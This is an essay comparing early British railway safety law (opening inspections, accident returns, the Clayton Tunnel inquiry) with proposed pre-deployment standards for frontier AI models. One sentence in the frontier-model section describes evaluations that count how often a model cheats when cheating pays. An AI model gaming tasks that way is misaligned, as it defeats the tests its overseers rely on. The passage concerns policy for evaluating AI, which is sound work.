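# Early railway safety law as a model for mandatory AI safety standards

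## Early railways, the regulation Acts and the comparison with AI

Between 1840 and 1889 the British Parliament passed a series of Acts on the supervision and safety of railways. The early Acts required a company to tell a government department, the Board of Trade, when it planned to open a line and when an accident had injured someone, and to admit the department's inspectors. The department did not gain a general power to make companies fit particular safety equipment on lines already carrying passengers until almost half a century later. Engineers and lawyers have since looked to the steam age for guidance on computers and, more recently, on artificial intelligence (AI). Legislators are now asking what a developer should have to show before it releases a powerful new AI model.

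### Britain's first railways

The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 with 27 miles of track. The Liverpool and Manchester, which used steam power from the start, followed in 1830. The network grew from 500 miles of line in 1838 to 5,000 in 1848 and 10,000 in 1860, according to the Peel Web's *The Growth and Impact of Railways*, a teaching page on the period. Passenger numbers rose from 5.5 million in 1838 to 111 million in 1855.

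Private companies built these lines. Each company needed its own Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could give it the right to buy land along the route and to run across public highways. In exchange, the Act capped tolls. Bailey (2003), in *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain*, notes that contemporaries widely regarded these private Acts as contracts, which Parliament could not fairly rewrite once shareholders had invested. L. L. Dillwyn, an MP and a director of the Great Western Railway, still argued in 1870 that Parliament had made its bargain with the companies and that "it would not now be right to impose additional liabilities upon them". This view mattered for safety because some 10,000 miles of line were open by 1860, so a rule that bound only new lines would leave most of the network as it was.

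Trains were a new kind of hazard because drivers could not steer round obstacles and iron wheels grip iron rails poorly. Early trains had only hand brakes, on the engine's tender and a few of the vehicles behind it, so at speed they often could not stop within the distance the driver could see. Safety therefore depended on the line ahead being clear, which the driver could not check. Companies mostly kept trains apart by waiting some minutes after one left before sending the next.

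The danger of railways was publicly known from the day the Liverpool and Manchester opened in September 1830. William Huskisson, an MP and former President of the Board of Trade, was a guest at the opening. He got down onto the track while his train was standing, and the locomotive Rocket, coming up on the other line, struck him. He died of his injuries. Parliament did not pass a general Act for the supervision of railways until ten years later, and the pressure for it came from people who were worried about prices.

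### The select committee of 1839–40

Parliament at first assumed that a railway would work like a canal or a turnpike road. The company would own the track, and anyone who paid the toll could run engines and carriages on it. James Morrison, a self-made draper who sat in the Commons, attacked this assumption in a speech of May 1836, quoted by Bailey. He argued that the first company to join two towns takes the best route and, if a rival appears, can cut its charges until the rival gives up, then restore them. Morrison wanted every new railway Act to let Parliament revise the charges from time to time, partly because engines and track were improving so quickly that a toll based on the machinery of 1836 would soon be far too high. He complained that members were legislating for railways "as if they had already attained to the highest degree of maturity". The House adopted none of his proposals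 at the time.

In 1839 traders petitioned the Commons, accusing the London and Birmingham Railway of monopolistic practices, and the House set up a select committee. The committee found that the legal right to run one's own train on a company's line was of little practical use, because a newcomer would have nowhere to take on water for the engine and no convenient station for picking up passengers.

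The committee also argued, on grounds of safety, that every railway needed "one system of management, under one superintending authority", with power to make and enforce rules for the protection of passengers. This was impossible if several owners ran trains on one track under their own rules. The company therefore had to have complete control of its line, even though this meant a monopoly, and a private body with so much power over the public needed public supervision.

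The committee reported again in 1840 and legislation followed the same year. The bill originally gave the government full access to the companies' accounts. Bailey records heavy criticism of this in Parliament, where it was not unusual for members to be railway directors. The final Act required only totals of traffic, a table of charges and a list of accidents involving injury. The Board of Trade acquired a Railway Department to run the new system, staffed by a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer.

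### The Acts from 1840 to 1889

The stated purpose of UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* was the "due Supervision of Railways". Under the Act, the Board of Trade could learn that a line was about to open and send someone to look at it, but it could not stop the opening. UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1842* gave it that power for passenger lines.

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* was a reduced version of what William Gladstone, then head of the Board of Trade, had wanted. It had two main parts. The first applied only to lines that Parliament authorised from 1844 onwards. Once such a line had been running for 21 years, the Treasury could reset its tolls if profits had averaged 10 per cent or more over three years, so long as it guaranteed the company that same 10 per cent. Alternatively, it could buy the line for 25 times its annual profit. Using either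 power required a further Act.

The second part dealt with poorer passengers. Every weekday, a company had to run at least one train each way along its line for a fare of no more than a penny a mile. The train had to stop at every station where passengers wanted it to and average at least 12 miles an hour, and its carriages had to have seats and protection from the weather, to the Board's satisfaction. A company could forfeit up to £20 a day if it refused, but paid no tax on the penny fares if it complied. The Board could relax any condition except the fare if the company offered passengers something better. None of these rules dealt with collisions. The cheap-train duty did reach some of the older companies, because it bound any company that asked Parliament to extend or amend its powers, as growing companies had to do.

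Parliament's later Acts returned to safety and added to what the Board could find out. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1868* is mostly about accounts and carriage, with a short part on passenger safety. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* gave inspectors much stronger powers of inquiry but expressly forbade them to interfere in any company's affairs. In April 1878, according to Hansard, the official record of debates, a minister brought the Lords a bill of practically one clause. It only required companies to report on continuous brakes, which act on every vehicle of a train, as they already did on interlocking, the mechanism that stops a signalman from setting points and signals in conflicting positions. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* introduced compulsion for continuous brakes, interlocking and the block system, under which only one train at a time may enter a section of track.

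| Year | Act | What it required or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Railway Regulation Act | One month's notice before a line opened, returns of accidents and traffic, and entry for inspectors |
| 1842 | Railway Regulation Act | Inspection before a passenger line opened, with power to postpone the opening if the inspector reported danger |
| 1844 | Railway Regulation Act | A daily cheap train with seats and cover, and reserve powers over the tolls and purchase of future lines |
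| 1868 | Regulation of Railways Act | Uniform accounts, and a means for passengers to alert the crew on trains running over 20 miles without a stop |
| 1871 | Regulation of Railways Act | Notice of more kinds of accident, power to summon railway staff and documents, and published accident reports |
| 1878 | Railway Returns (Continuous Brakes) Act | Returns every half-year on the use of continuous brakes |
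| 1889 | Regulation of Railways Act | Block system, interlocking and continuous brakes on passenger lines wherever the Board ordered them |

The first Acts required companies to give notice, allow access and submit accident returns. Parliament did not set general technical standards for lines already open until 1889, though it had imposed a few single remedies on them well before then. In 1842 it told companies to keep level-crossing gates shut across the road and to maintain fences along the whole of their lines. In 1868 it required them to let passengers alert the crew, on old lines as well as new. These were cheap measures against dangers that anyone could understand. Signalling and brakes cost far more, and the companies disputed which designs were best.

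### Frontier models and pre-deployment standards

A frontier model that its developer has not yet released is the closest equivalent in AI to a new railway awaiting its first passengers. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its developer does not write out its behaviour line by line, as in an ordinary program, but trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it performs well across a wide range of tasks.

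A statute needs a threshold that officials can measure, but which models count as "among the most capable of its time" keeps changing. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and also used more than 10^26 computing operations. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, shows that these thresholds would have become badly outdated. As computing gets cheaper, a model that uses more than 10^26 operations soon costs less than $100 million, and the bill let officials revise the number of operations from 2027 but gave them no way to lower the sum of money. More efficient training also lets capable models stay below the operations threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which appeared in early 2025, used an estimated 3 per cent of that number, yet on one benchmark it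 beat models that had been at the frontier a few months earlier. An early draft of the bill had also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the limit, but that clause was dropped under political pressure. Morrison had raised much the same objection to fixed limits in 1836, when he argued against setting a railway's tolls permanently.

Release means making a model available to people outside the organisation that built it. Developers often keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, so they can still change or withdraw the model. Some publish the weights instead and cannot then recall the copies. A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a rule tied to public release alone would miss some important uses. A railway was simpler because it began carrying passengers on a definite day.

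An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give the model a computer network to break into and record how far it gets, or set up a situation in which it could gain by cheating and count how often it cheats. A pre-deployment standard is a requirement that a model must meet before release or use. A workable standard must specify which evaluations count, what result is good enough, who judges the result and what happens to a model that fails.

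Laws differ in who makes that judgement. The California bill required developers to assess a model's risks before release and to be able to shut it down completely but, as Lindsey points out, they did not need the government to find the model safe before releasing it. Under American drug law, a manufacturer must first satisfy the regulator that a drug is safe. The railway rule of 1842 falls somewhere between the two, since the company declared its own line ready and could open it unless an inspector reported a danger.

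### Earlier comparisons

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, made an early and influential comparison of this kind in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1992), though she wrote about boilers and said little about railway law. James Watt had refused to build high-pressure engines because he thought they would explode. After his patent expired in 1800, others built them and explosions followed, most notoriously on steamboats. Engineers fitted safety valves, along with lead plugs designed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson gives two reasons. Nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler until well after the middle of the century, so engineers designed the devices by guesswork. They also assumed that operators would be careful, but many had little training and stood to gain by overriding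 the devices, and critics then mostly blamed the operators for the explosions.

Leveson thought software engineering was in a similar state, with invention running ahead of knowledge. The paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), recommends simple designs, independent safety devices that do not rely on the software, and experiments to find out whether favoured methods work. It does not recommend holding the technology back, as Watt tried to do with high-pressure steam, which he delayed only a little. Leveson preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high-voltage current too dangerous as it stood and set about making it safe.

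The history is convincing on the safety devices but weaker on regulation. Leveson credits enforced standards with a dramatic fall in British boiler explosions and compares 14 deaths in Britain by 1905 with 383 in the United States, but these totals don't account for how many boilers each country had. The advice on simplicity is also hard to apply to frontier models. Leveson's good example was a reactor shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, short enough for people to check, but people can't read through a model's weights in the same way.

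In *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us*, Parsons, Rivett and Anderson (2023) draw lessons for self-driving vehicles from steam-age accidents, including Huskisson's death and the 1861 Clayton Tunnel collision, which killed 23 people after confusion over signals. They argue that such accidents led to better locomotives, safer working methods and new legislation. They expect self-driving vehicles to have some accidents whatever is done, because machine learning may respond unpredictably to situations its designers did not foresee, and they conclude that the railway cases are still instructive. This is persuasive for vehicles, because a car crash, like a train crash, happens at a known place and leaves wreckage to examine. But when a language model gives someone dangerous help, there may be no scene to examine, and the developer may never hear of it.

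Lindsey, writing as a law student, is the only one of these authors to deal with frontier AI directly, and compares the California bill with American steamboat and food laws and Britain's "Red Flag" Act of 1865. In Lindsey's account, the American laws disappointed at first because their standards were vague or too narrow and their enforcement was weak, while the British law failed because it was too strict. With steam traction engines of up to 14 tons in mind, Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The limits still applied when light motor cars arrived, and Parliament did not lift them until 1896. Lindsey concludes that laws on a new technology succeed only if they combine technical expertise, central oversight and some means of keeping up with change, and that they must govern how people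 use the technology as well as how firms build it.

Lindsey faults the California bill both for leaving technical details to an agency and for writing fixed numbers into the statute, and these complaints are in some tension. An expert central body that can revise its own standards would answer both, which is roughly what Lindsey concludes. Lindsey reports the claim that the Red Flag Act cost Britain its lead in motor cars, but doesn't try to prove it. The survey unfortunately omits railway law, which is a hard test for the conclusion. From 1840 Britain had a central department with an engineer on its staff, but for 49 years it could do little more than advise the companies on how to signal and brake the trains they were already running.

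## Inspection before a railway could open

Under the UK Parliament's Act of 1840, a company had to write to the Board of Trade one calendar month before it opened a railway, or any part of one, to passengers or goods. A company that opened without notice owed £20 for each day the line ran until one month after it gave notice. The Board could authorise "any proper Person" to inspect any railway, old or new. The inspector could enter at reasonable times and examine the track, stations, works, engines and carriages. Anyone who wilfully obstructed him could be fined up to £10, and imprisoned for up to three months if they did not pay.

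If an inspector found a line unsafe, the Board could urge the company to delay opening but could not force it to. One MP still thought the bill premature. In a Commons debate on the bill, recorded in Hansard's *Railways*, he recalled being in a very small minority on the select committee when he objected to any legislation with "their present imperfect information".

A run of accidents followed in the autumn of 1840. Hansard records Gladstone saying, when he introduced the 1842 bill, that ministers had responded by proposing to take "a very large amount of discretionary power in the management of railroads", but that a committee examined this earlier bill and found that the Board's existing powers had, on the whole, worked well. The Act passed in July 1842 was much narrower. It left the companies to run their railways and gave the Board its strongest power only before a line carried its first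 passengers.

### The procedure from 1842

UK Parliament's Act of 1842 replaced the old notice rule with one that covered only passenger lines, so a company no longer had to notify the Board before opening a line to goods alone. For a passenger line, the company had to send the Board two notices. The first, sent at least a month before the opening, stated that the company intended to open the line. The second, sent at least ten days before the opening, gave the time when the company thought the line would be "sufficiently completed for the safe Conveyance of Passengers" and ready for inspection.

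An inspecting officer then examined the line. To object to the opening, the Act required him to report in writing that it would be dangerous to the public, either because the works or track were incomplete or because the company had an insufficient "Establishment for working" the railway, which meant its staff and its arrangements for running trains. The Board could then order the company to postpone the opening for up to a month. The Act set no limit on the number of further orders, but before each one an officer had to inspect the line again and still think it dangerous. An order bound the company only if the Board sent a copy of the officer's report with it.

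If both notices had expired and the Board had issued no order, the company could open the railway even if no one had inspected it. The Board could also ignore an adverse report.

A company that opened in defiance of an order owed £20 a day, the same as for opening without notice. Captain Douglas Galton, an army engineer, wrote the Railway Department's report for 1858, *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*. It shows that British and Irish railways took an average of £2,572 per mile of line that year, or about £7 a day, so the fine equalled one day's takings on roughly three miles. It also shows that the London and North Western, one of the largest companies, took £1,311,650 in the first five months of 1859. At that rate, nearly £8,700 a day, the company would have earned back the fine in a little over three minutes.

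The fine mattered much more to a small company. A 12-mile line in Ireland that earned the Irish average would have taken about £34 a day. Irish companies spent some 40 per cent of their receipts on running their railways, which would have left about £20 a day, almost exactly the fine. A new country line probably earned less than the average at first, so the fine was large enough to make opening early pointless for its owners.

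The London and North Western appears five times in Galton's list of lines whose opening the Board postponed in 1858. The fine can't have been what persuaded the company to cooperate. Part of the reason may be the rule that the company be sent the report. A company that opened against an order would already have had a signed statement of the danger, and would have found it hard to explain why it opened anyway if a passenger was then hurt.

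### Comber to Ballynahinch, 1858

Galton's list has 39 entries, in a year when companies opened 426 miles of new line, so postponement was evidently common. The first entry is a single-track line of about 12 miles that the Belfast and County Down Railway had built from Comber to Ballynahinch, in the north of Ireland. Letters between the company, the Board and three inspecting officers show what an opening inspection involved.

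The company sent its notices on 18 June 1858. Five days later its chief engineer, Sir John MacNeill, went over the line, found it less advanced than he had expected, and had the ten-day notice withdrawn. The Board had already instructed Captain Henry Tyler to inspect the line, and he did so anyway. He wrote on 26 June, in *Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway*, that the track was substantial but that much of the bolting and spiking remained to be done. The junction signals at Comber and some of the fences and level-crossing gates were not up. In places the rock sides of the cuttings were too close to passing carriages. He wanted a change to the ironwork of one bridge and a buffer at the end of the line, and he was waiting for the company to certify how it would work a single track safely. The company supplied the certificate a few days later, promising never to have more than one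 engine on the line at a time unless two were coupled together in one train.

Lieutenant-Colonel William Yolland inspected the line on 15 July, found most of Tyler's list still outstanding, and added to it. Signalmen could not see some of their own distant signals, which warn a driver well before he reaches a station, so the company would have to put up repeating signals where the men could see them. The distant signals also had to be hung differently, "so as to stand at danger in the event of the wire breaking". This is an early example of what engineers now call fail-safe design, in which a fault leaves the equipment in its safe state. On 17 July the Board ordered the company to postpone the opening for a month.

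Yolland had also found that the railway crossed a parish road on the level near Saintfield, where Parliament had not authorised a crossing. When the company applied for its Act, it had asked for eight level crossings between Comber and Downpatrick. An officer of the Board reported against five of them, and Parliament allowed the other three. The builders then confused two roads at Saintfield, putting a bridge where the company was allowed a crossing and a crossing where it was supposed to build a bridge. The company apologised and described the roads as "within a few perches of each other" (a perch is five and a half yards), but an officer measured the distance along the railway as 417 yards.

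That officer was Captain George Ross, who made the third inspection on 10 August. The bolting and fencing were now in order, and the company had moved the platform posts at Comber from less than three feet from the edge to five feet. But several signals were missing or unaltered and there were still no buffers, so on 13 August the Board postponed the opening for another month. Ross returned on 25 August to look at the crossing. The directors, who came with him, asked him to report that the road was quiet and that the townspeople rather preferred the crossing to a bridge. He did so, and included MacNeill's estimates of about £1,600 for a bridge under the railway and £2,000 for one over it. On 30 August he reported that everything else was finished.

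On 8 September the Board wrote that it did "not object" to the opening, provided that the company kept to one engine at a time and began at once to build a bridge at Saintfield. The letter did not describe the line as safe. It came about eleven weeks after Tyler's report. If the company had opened the line on the day of the first order, it would have owed about £1,060 in fines by then, less than the price of the cheaper bridge.

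Nearly everything in these reports is something an officer could see or measure on a day's visit, such as a missing gate or a post too near the rails. The inspectors were good at finding unfinished work, and at Saintfield they found a departure from what Parliament had approved. The Act mentions only postponing an opening, but the reports show that the Board could offer to end a postponement in return for promises about what the company would build later and how it would run its trains from then on.

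### From individual demands to a published list

C. B. Byles, a signal engineer with the Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway, describes in *The First Principles of Railway Signalling* (1910) how the officers' demands became standard. At first the Board told each company separately, before the inspection, what safety provisions the officer would expect to find. Later it put these demands into a general memorandum, which it sent to all the companies and revised from time to time. The memorandum also listed the plans and other documents that a company had to send in, so that the officer knew before he arrived exactly what he would inspect. By Byles's time the officer gave special attention to the signalling and tested the interlocking throughout.

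Robert Ferris's *Hatton Station*, a page on a local railway-history site, identifies a letter that Galton issued on 29 April 1858 as the first official document of this kind. The letter was short, and its last sentence required turntables for engines at terminal stations. The Stratford-on-Avon Railway, which opened in October 1860, duly had turntables at its Stratford terminus and at the Hatton junction. By 1892 the requirements filled a fifteen-page book.

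Yolland visited Ballynahinch less than three months after the letter and noted that the company had not installed a turntable. Tyler's report had not mentioned one. The company had told the Board that it planned to use a tank engine, which carries its own coal and water and can run in either direction, so it needed a turntable less than most companies did. It built one anyway. A general list saved companies from guessing what an officer would want, but it could also make them pay for things their line hardly needed.

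The Act of 1842 contained no technical standards, and the Board never had to ask Parliament to approve the list. The Board could enforce the list only through its power to postpone a line's opening. Byles thought this gave the Board "practically unlimited powers" over the equipment of new lines, but he also shows that it used them cautiously. The memoranda generally followed the best practice of the leading railways, and the Board never tried to insist on equipment that had not already "stood the test of experience". Byles thought the memoranda were most valuable for the smaller and less progressive companies. The list therefore spread good practice from the best railways to the others, but it could not improve practice at the best railways. This caution was probably sensible, because the Board's officers had less experience of running trains than the people they were inspecting.

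### The inspectors and their critics

The Act of 1840 barred anyone from becoming an inspector if, within the previous year, he had been a director of a railway company or had held "any Office of Trust or Profit" under one. The main railways were barely ten years old in 1840, so the rule must have excluded many of the people who understood them best. The Board took nearly all its officers from the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps. Captain Joshua Coddington, who became an inspector in 1844, had worked on the mapping of Ireland and spent about seven years in Bermuda, partly on the defences of a dockyard, according to SteamIndex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*.

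The ban on recent railway employees did not cover officers who left to join a company. Railway companies often invited Coddington to manage their lines while he was still inspecting, and after three years he became general manager of the Caledonian Railway, on very good terms and with ten years' employment guaranteed. The biography praises his character and does not suggest that he favoured anyone, but an officer who hopes to work for the companies has a reason not to annoy them.

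Parliament also wanted independence at a higher level. For a few years from 1846, a separate body, the Railway Commissioners, took over the department's work, with much of its staff moving across from the Board of Trade. According to Hansard, a speaker told the Commons in May 1847 that the aim had been to find members with no railway connections, who would be "free from the suspicion of partiality". But in June 1848, also according to Hansard, a peer told the Lords that the new body's reports had never received much confidence.

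There were also very few inspectors. A reorganisation in November 1846 left only two, just as railway building was reaching its peak. By Galton's figures, companies opened 204 miles of line in 1844 and 1,182 in 1848. The workload remained heavy for the rest of the century. SteamIndex credits Charles Hutchinson, who served from 1867 to 1895, with 6,500 inspections of railways and tramways and 1,100 accident inquiries. This works out at more than four inspections a week for 28 years, with an accident to investigate every nine or ten days. He also reportedly travelled 1,250,000 miles for this work, about 45,000 a year, so much of his time must have gone on travel. An inspector with so many lines to see could check each against a list, but he could hardly have repeated the calculations behind every bridge.

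The worst quarrel over the officers' competence concerned a bridge of a new type. The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway finished a viaduct over the River Trent at Torksey late in 1849. Its engineer, John Fowler, had carried the track across the river on hollow wrought-iron girders, in two spans of 130 feet each. According to the magazine Rail Engineer, Captain Lintorn Simmons, who had earlier investigated the fatal collapse of an iron bridge over the River Dee, inspected the viaduct on 21 December and had four locomotives driven onto one span. It sank by nearly an inch and a quarter, more than he thought it should. He also disliked the riveting and reported that the bridge would be a danger to the public because of "the insufficiency of the works". The Act did not obviously allow this objection, since it referred to incomplete works and an insufficient establishment, and the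 Torksey bridge was complete.

Fowler pointed out that Simmons had assumed the locomotives weighed 80 tons, when they weighed 148. Simmons redid his calculations and kept his conclusion. Fowler eventually asked him how strong the bridge had to be. Simmons answered that with 400 tons on one span, including the span's own weight, the pressure on the top plate should not exceed five tons per square inch. Fowler thought this much too strict. He believed that Eaton Hodgkinson, a mathematician who had helped develop such girders, had shown that eight tons was perfectly safe. Simmons replied that Hodgkinson's figure was for a girder without joints.

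Fowler then argued that the bridge already met the demand. Each girder ran continuously over the pier in the middle of the river, so the part beyond the pier helped to hold up the part under load. Simmons had instead treated the two spans as separate beams, each resting on its own supports. Two other engineers, William Pole and Charles Wild, checked this, one by calculation and the other by experiment. They found that each span behaved like a separate beam of only about 108 feet, and that the pressure under Simmons's load would be about 4.6 tons. On 26 March 1850 they met Simmons on the viaduct, loaded one span with 144 tons of wagons and measured how far the girders bent at ten-foot intervals. Every reading was within 0.13 of an inch of their predictions, and Simmons conceded.

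According to *Torksey Viaduct*, a page in the online industrial history Grace's Guide, the company had also been pressing the Railway Commissioners, who let it use the bridge at its own risk. The page also records that in 1848 another officer, Captain Wynne, had approved a similar Fowler bridge with longer spans a little further down the Trent. Before the Board had a published list, a company's chances of approval could depend on which officer carried out the inspection.

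The Institution of Civil Engineers, the profession's leading body, took Fowler's side. One of its members, John Scott Russell, complained of attempts to restrict "the free exercise of the talent and ingenuity of engineers". Its secretary, Charles Manby, accepted that the officers were skilled in their military duties but thought they were "placed in a false position" when put in charge of civil works.

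The engineers were right about the girders. Simmons had missed the point on which the bridge's strength depended, and he had got the weight of his own test load badly wrong. But Torksey is less convincing as a general case against inspection. Simmons readily admitted that he was no expert on girders of this kind, but neither was Fowler, and only Hodgkinson and the engineer William Fairbairn were. The careful calculations and the decisive test came after Simmons refused to pass the bridge, and partly because of his refusal, which delayed the company by about three months. The viaduct carried trains until 1959, though the railway had to strengthen it twice as loads grew. The inspectors' reputation suffered more from the opposite mistake of passing structures that later failed.

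### New lines and old ones

The officers could apply their requirements, however strict, only to what was new. Galton's letter of April 1858 could affect at most the 426 miles that opened that year, less than a twentieth of the network at the year's end. The trunk lines between the largest cities were among the oldest, and most traffic ran on lines that already existed.

Byles calls the result "a curious anomaly". A new branch with a few trains a day opened with every safety device the Board then thought necessary, while an older line with perhaps far more traffic might have none of them. The Board could not order the older line's owners to fit them, even when their absence had caused an accident. Byles adds that most railways fitted them voluntarily and early, but that the anomaly persisted "to a very large extent" until 1889. The Board also extracted promises when a line opened. The Belfast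 company's promise about engines applied for as long as its line was open, while the owners of an older railway had never had to promise anything.

It was also unclear which changes to an open line the Act of 1842 covered. The Act applied to any railway "or Portion of any Railway", and companies did not always take this to include a new siding or a rebuilt junction. Section 5 of the Act of 1871 settled the matter by extending the opening inspection to any additional line, deviation, station, junction or level crossing that a company built on or connected to a passenger railway after the original inspection. Because a month's notice was excessive for a small job, the Board could waive it. According to Byles, the Board usually gave provisional permission for such works, and an officer inspected them after the company had brought them into use. The company agreed in advance to carry out whatever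 he asked for.

The change of 1871 let the Board apply its requirements for new works to parts of the old network for the first time. A company that rebuilt a station or junction now had to bring the new work up to the current requirements. But the company decided when to rebuild, and it could leave an old junction as it was, however busy it had become, without having to meet them.

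## Accident reports and public inquiries

An old junction might never have an opening inspection, but an inspecting officer would usually examine it after a bad collision. He could investigate an accident on any line and recommend any change, but he could not order one. His influence over the existing network depended on what he could find out and on who would act on his report.

### What companies had to report

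Section 7 of the UK Parliament's Act of 1842 required a railway company to tell the Board of Trade within 48 hours about any accident that caused serious injury to "the Public using" its railway. A company that wilfully failed to do so owed £5 for each day it did not report. Section 8 let the Board order a company to send returns of serious accidents, "whether attended with personal Injury or not", in whatever form the Board wanted. A company that took longer than 14 days to send them also owed £5 a day.

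Chance often decides whether a collision hurts anyone, so a department that heard only about accidents that injured passengers would have missed much of what was going wrong. One night in March 1856, a mail train on the Chester and Holyhead Railway ran into the back of a goods train near Bangor. The mail train's driver had slowed down, and Captain Tyler heard of no injured passengers, according to his report in the Board of Trade's *Accidents Appertaining to the Management*. The collision killed one man, a railway brakesman riding in the goods train's van. Section 7 arguably did not oblige the company to report this accident.

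Section 8 also protected the companies by making their returns "privileged Communications" that could not be evidence in any court. Without this rule, a company would have had good reason to write as little as possible. After a collision that hurt no one, for example, an honest return might have described a faulty signal. If the same fault had injured a passenger a year later, the passenger's lawyer could have used the return to prove that the company had known about it. The rule removed that risk and did fairly little harm to injured passengers, who could still sue on other evidence. Legislators who want AI developers to report their own incidents face the same problem, because a candid report could be used to sue the developer.

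However, the protection covered only the returns that the Board requested under section 8, not the 48-hour notices, and the Act did not mention what railwaymen told an inspector. The Act of 1871 gave inspectors the power to question witnesses but did not bar courts from using the answers, although *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development...*, a law paper that compares railway safety with the regulation of the internet, says that courts could not use them. A signalman who feared a manslaughter charge can't have been sure that his answers would not be used against him.

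### The Clayton Tunnel collision

Igniting the Flame of Unity's *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, a page on a railway-history site, transcribes Tyler's report on what was then Britain's worst railway accident. The tunnel is about a mile and a quarter long and lies five miles from Brighton on the main line to London. On the open line south of it, the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway relied on a printed rule that trains must run at least five minutes apart. The company took more care in the tunnel, where a signalman at each end used a single-needle telegraph to tell the other when a train entered or left.

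Killick, the signalman at the south end, also controlled a signal 300 yards in front of his hut. Each passing engine was supposed to set it to danger by pressing a treadle beside the rail, and Killick reset it when the tunnel was clear.

On Sunday 25 August 1861, three trains for London left Brighton within about seven minutes. An excursion from Portsmouth, already late, left at 8.28, an excursion from Brighton at 8.30 or 8.31, and the ordinary train at about 8.35. When the Portsmouth excursion reached Clayton Tunnel, the signal failed to turn to danger behind it. Killick, the signalman at the south end, telegraphed "train in" to Brown, the signalman at the north end, but did not set the signal by hand in time. The Brighton excursion came up about three minutes later and passed the signal, which still showed "all right". Killick ran out of his hut with a red flag. The driver saw it as he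 entered the tunnel, stopped inside and began to back out.

Meanwhile the Portsmouth excursion had left the tunnel, and Brown reported that it was out. Killick telegraphed "train in" again for the Brighton excursion and, soon afterwards, asked whether the train was out. Brown thought he meant the Portsmouth excursion and answered yes. Killick cleared his signal and showed a white flag to the ordinary train, which entered the tunnel at 25 miles an hour or more and struck the Brighton excursion, which was reversing, about 200 yards inside. The ordinary train's engine climbed onto the excursion's rear carriages until its funnel hit the tunnel roof, 24 feet up. Of the 589 passengers in the two trains, 23 died and 176 were hurt.

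Tyler had to reconstruct this from witnesses who disagreed. The station master at Brighton gave departure times of 8.22, 8.27 and 8.36, which would have satisfied the five-minute rule. Tyler rejected these times because the drivers, guards and signalmen, who had looked at other clocks, contradicted them. Brown said that Killick's question had reached him only after the collision. Tyler thought this unlikely because Killick would hardly have cleared the signal for the ordinary train without an answer, and because a passenger and a guard supported other parts of Killick's story.

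He then named the company's system of working as the main cause, and treated the signalmen's mistakes as secondary because they were "the result of this defective system". One needle served both tracks, so the men could not leave it pointing to "blocked" while a train was inside, and had to rely on memory. With a needle for each track, Brown could have fixed the London one at "blocked" when the Brighton excursion went in, and looked at it to answer Killick's question. Neither man kept a written record of the trains. Outside the tunnel, the company separated trains by time on a line so curved that in places a driver could hardly see a quarter of a mile ahead.

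Tyler found that the company did not keep to its own five-minute interval between trains. A signalman in the Brighton station yard had stopped requiring more than three minutes, while the traffic manager believed that everyone was following the rule. Killick and Brown had just begun a 24-hour shift, which they worked on alternate Sundays to get a whole day with their families. The traffic manager had intended 18 hours, but Tyler thought nobody should work more than 12 in such a post. He thought nobody had improved the arrangements at the tunnel because they had run for eight or nine years without an accident.

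Tyler recommended that the company use the telegraph to keep trains apart by distance on the whole stretch from Brighton to Hassock's Gate, the station north of the tunnel. The company already used this method, called the block system, on some 20 miles of line nearer London that it shared with another company. Tyler thought the change would probably need no extra signalmen, because the two at the tunnel could move to better positions. He had "no doubt" that the company would take some such step after "the frightful lesson which they have experienced".

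According to Igniting the Flame of Unity, the company did nothing about the recommendation. It argued that better mechanical safeguards would make the men less alert, and that one had failed in this accident. The site's account of the aftermath should be treated with some caution, because it also credits Tyler with recommending continuous brakes, which do not appear in the report it transcribes. The company's argument had some merit. Tyler himself had never recommended self-acting signals for general use, because he feared that men who could nearly always rely on them would neglect to check. But the argument is a weak answer to his actual proposals, a needle fixed at "blocked" and a written register, because the signalman would still have to do his job and these would only remind him of what he had already done.

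Tyler could not set a deadline for his recommendations, and the Board could not punish the company for ignoring them. Parliament did not make the block system compulsory until 1889, after a collision at Armagh killed 78 people.

### Inquests

When an accident killed someone, a coroner's inquest usually came first. The coroner sat with a jury of local people, who heard witnesses and gave a verdict on how the victims had died. In 1841, an accident on the same railway killed four people at Hayward's Heath. A newspaper report reprinted in Cuckfield Connections' *1841* (2025) described the jury as 12 of the "resident gentry of Sussex". They met in a small wooden inn beside the station.

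The Spectator's *Collision on the Brighton Railway*, sent while the jury was still sitting, complained of "absurd and trivial questions" at the Clayton inquest, which the audience often met with derisive laughter. But Tyler, who attended, called the coroner's investigation able and careful. He drew much of his evidence from it, so the inquest and the inquiry were less separate than their different purposes might suggest.

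But they reached very different conclusions. The inquest jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against the man who had started the three trains too close together. Tyler also criticised him, but thought that short intervals were more dangerous on the open line than in the tunnel, and that the man could not have expected this particular accident. The jury at his trial acquitted him. Another inquest jury had just returned a manslaughter verdict against a young signalman after a collision at Hampstead. The Spectator welcomed both manslaughter verdicts because a trial would produce a full inquiry on oath, but it also saw the two prisoners as scapegoats for "a system which postpones security to profit".

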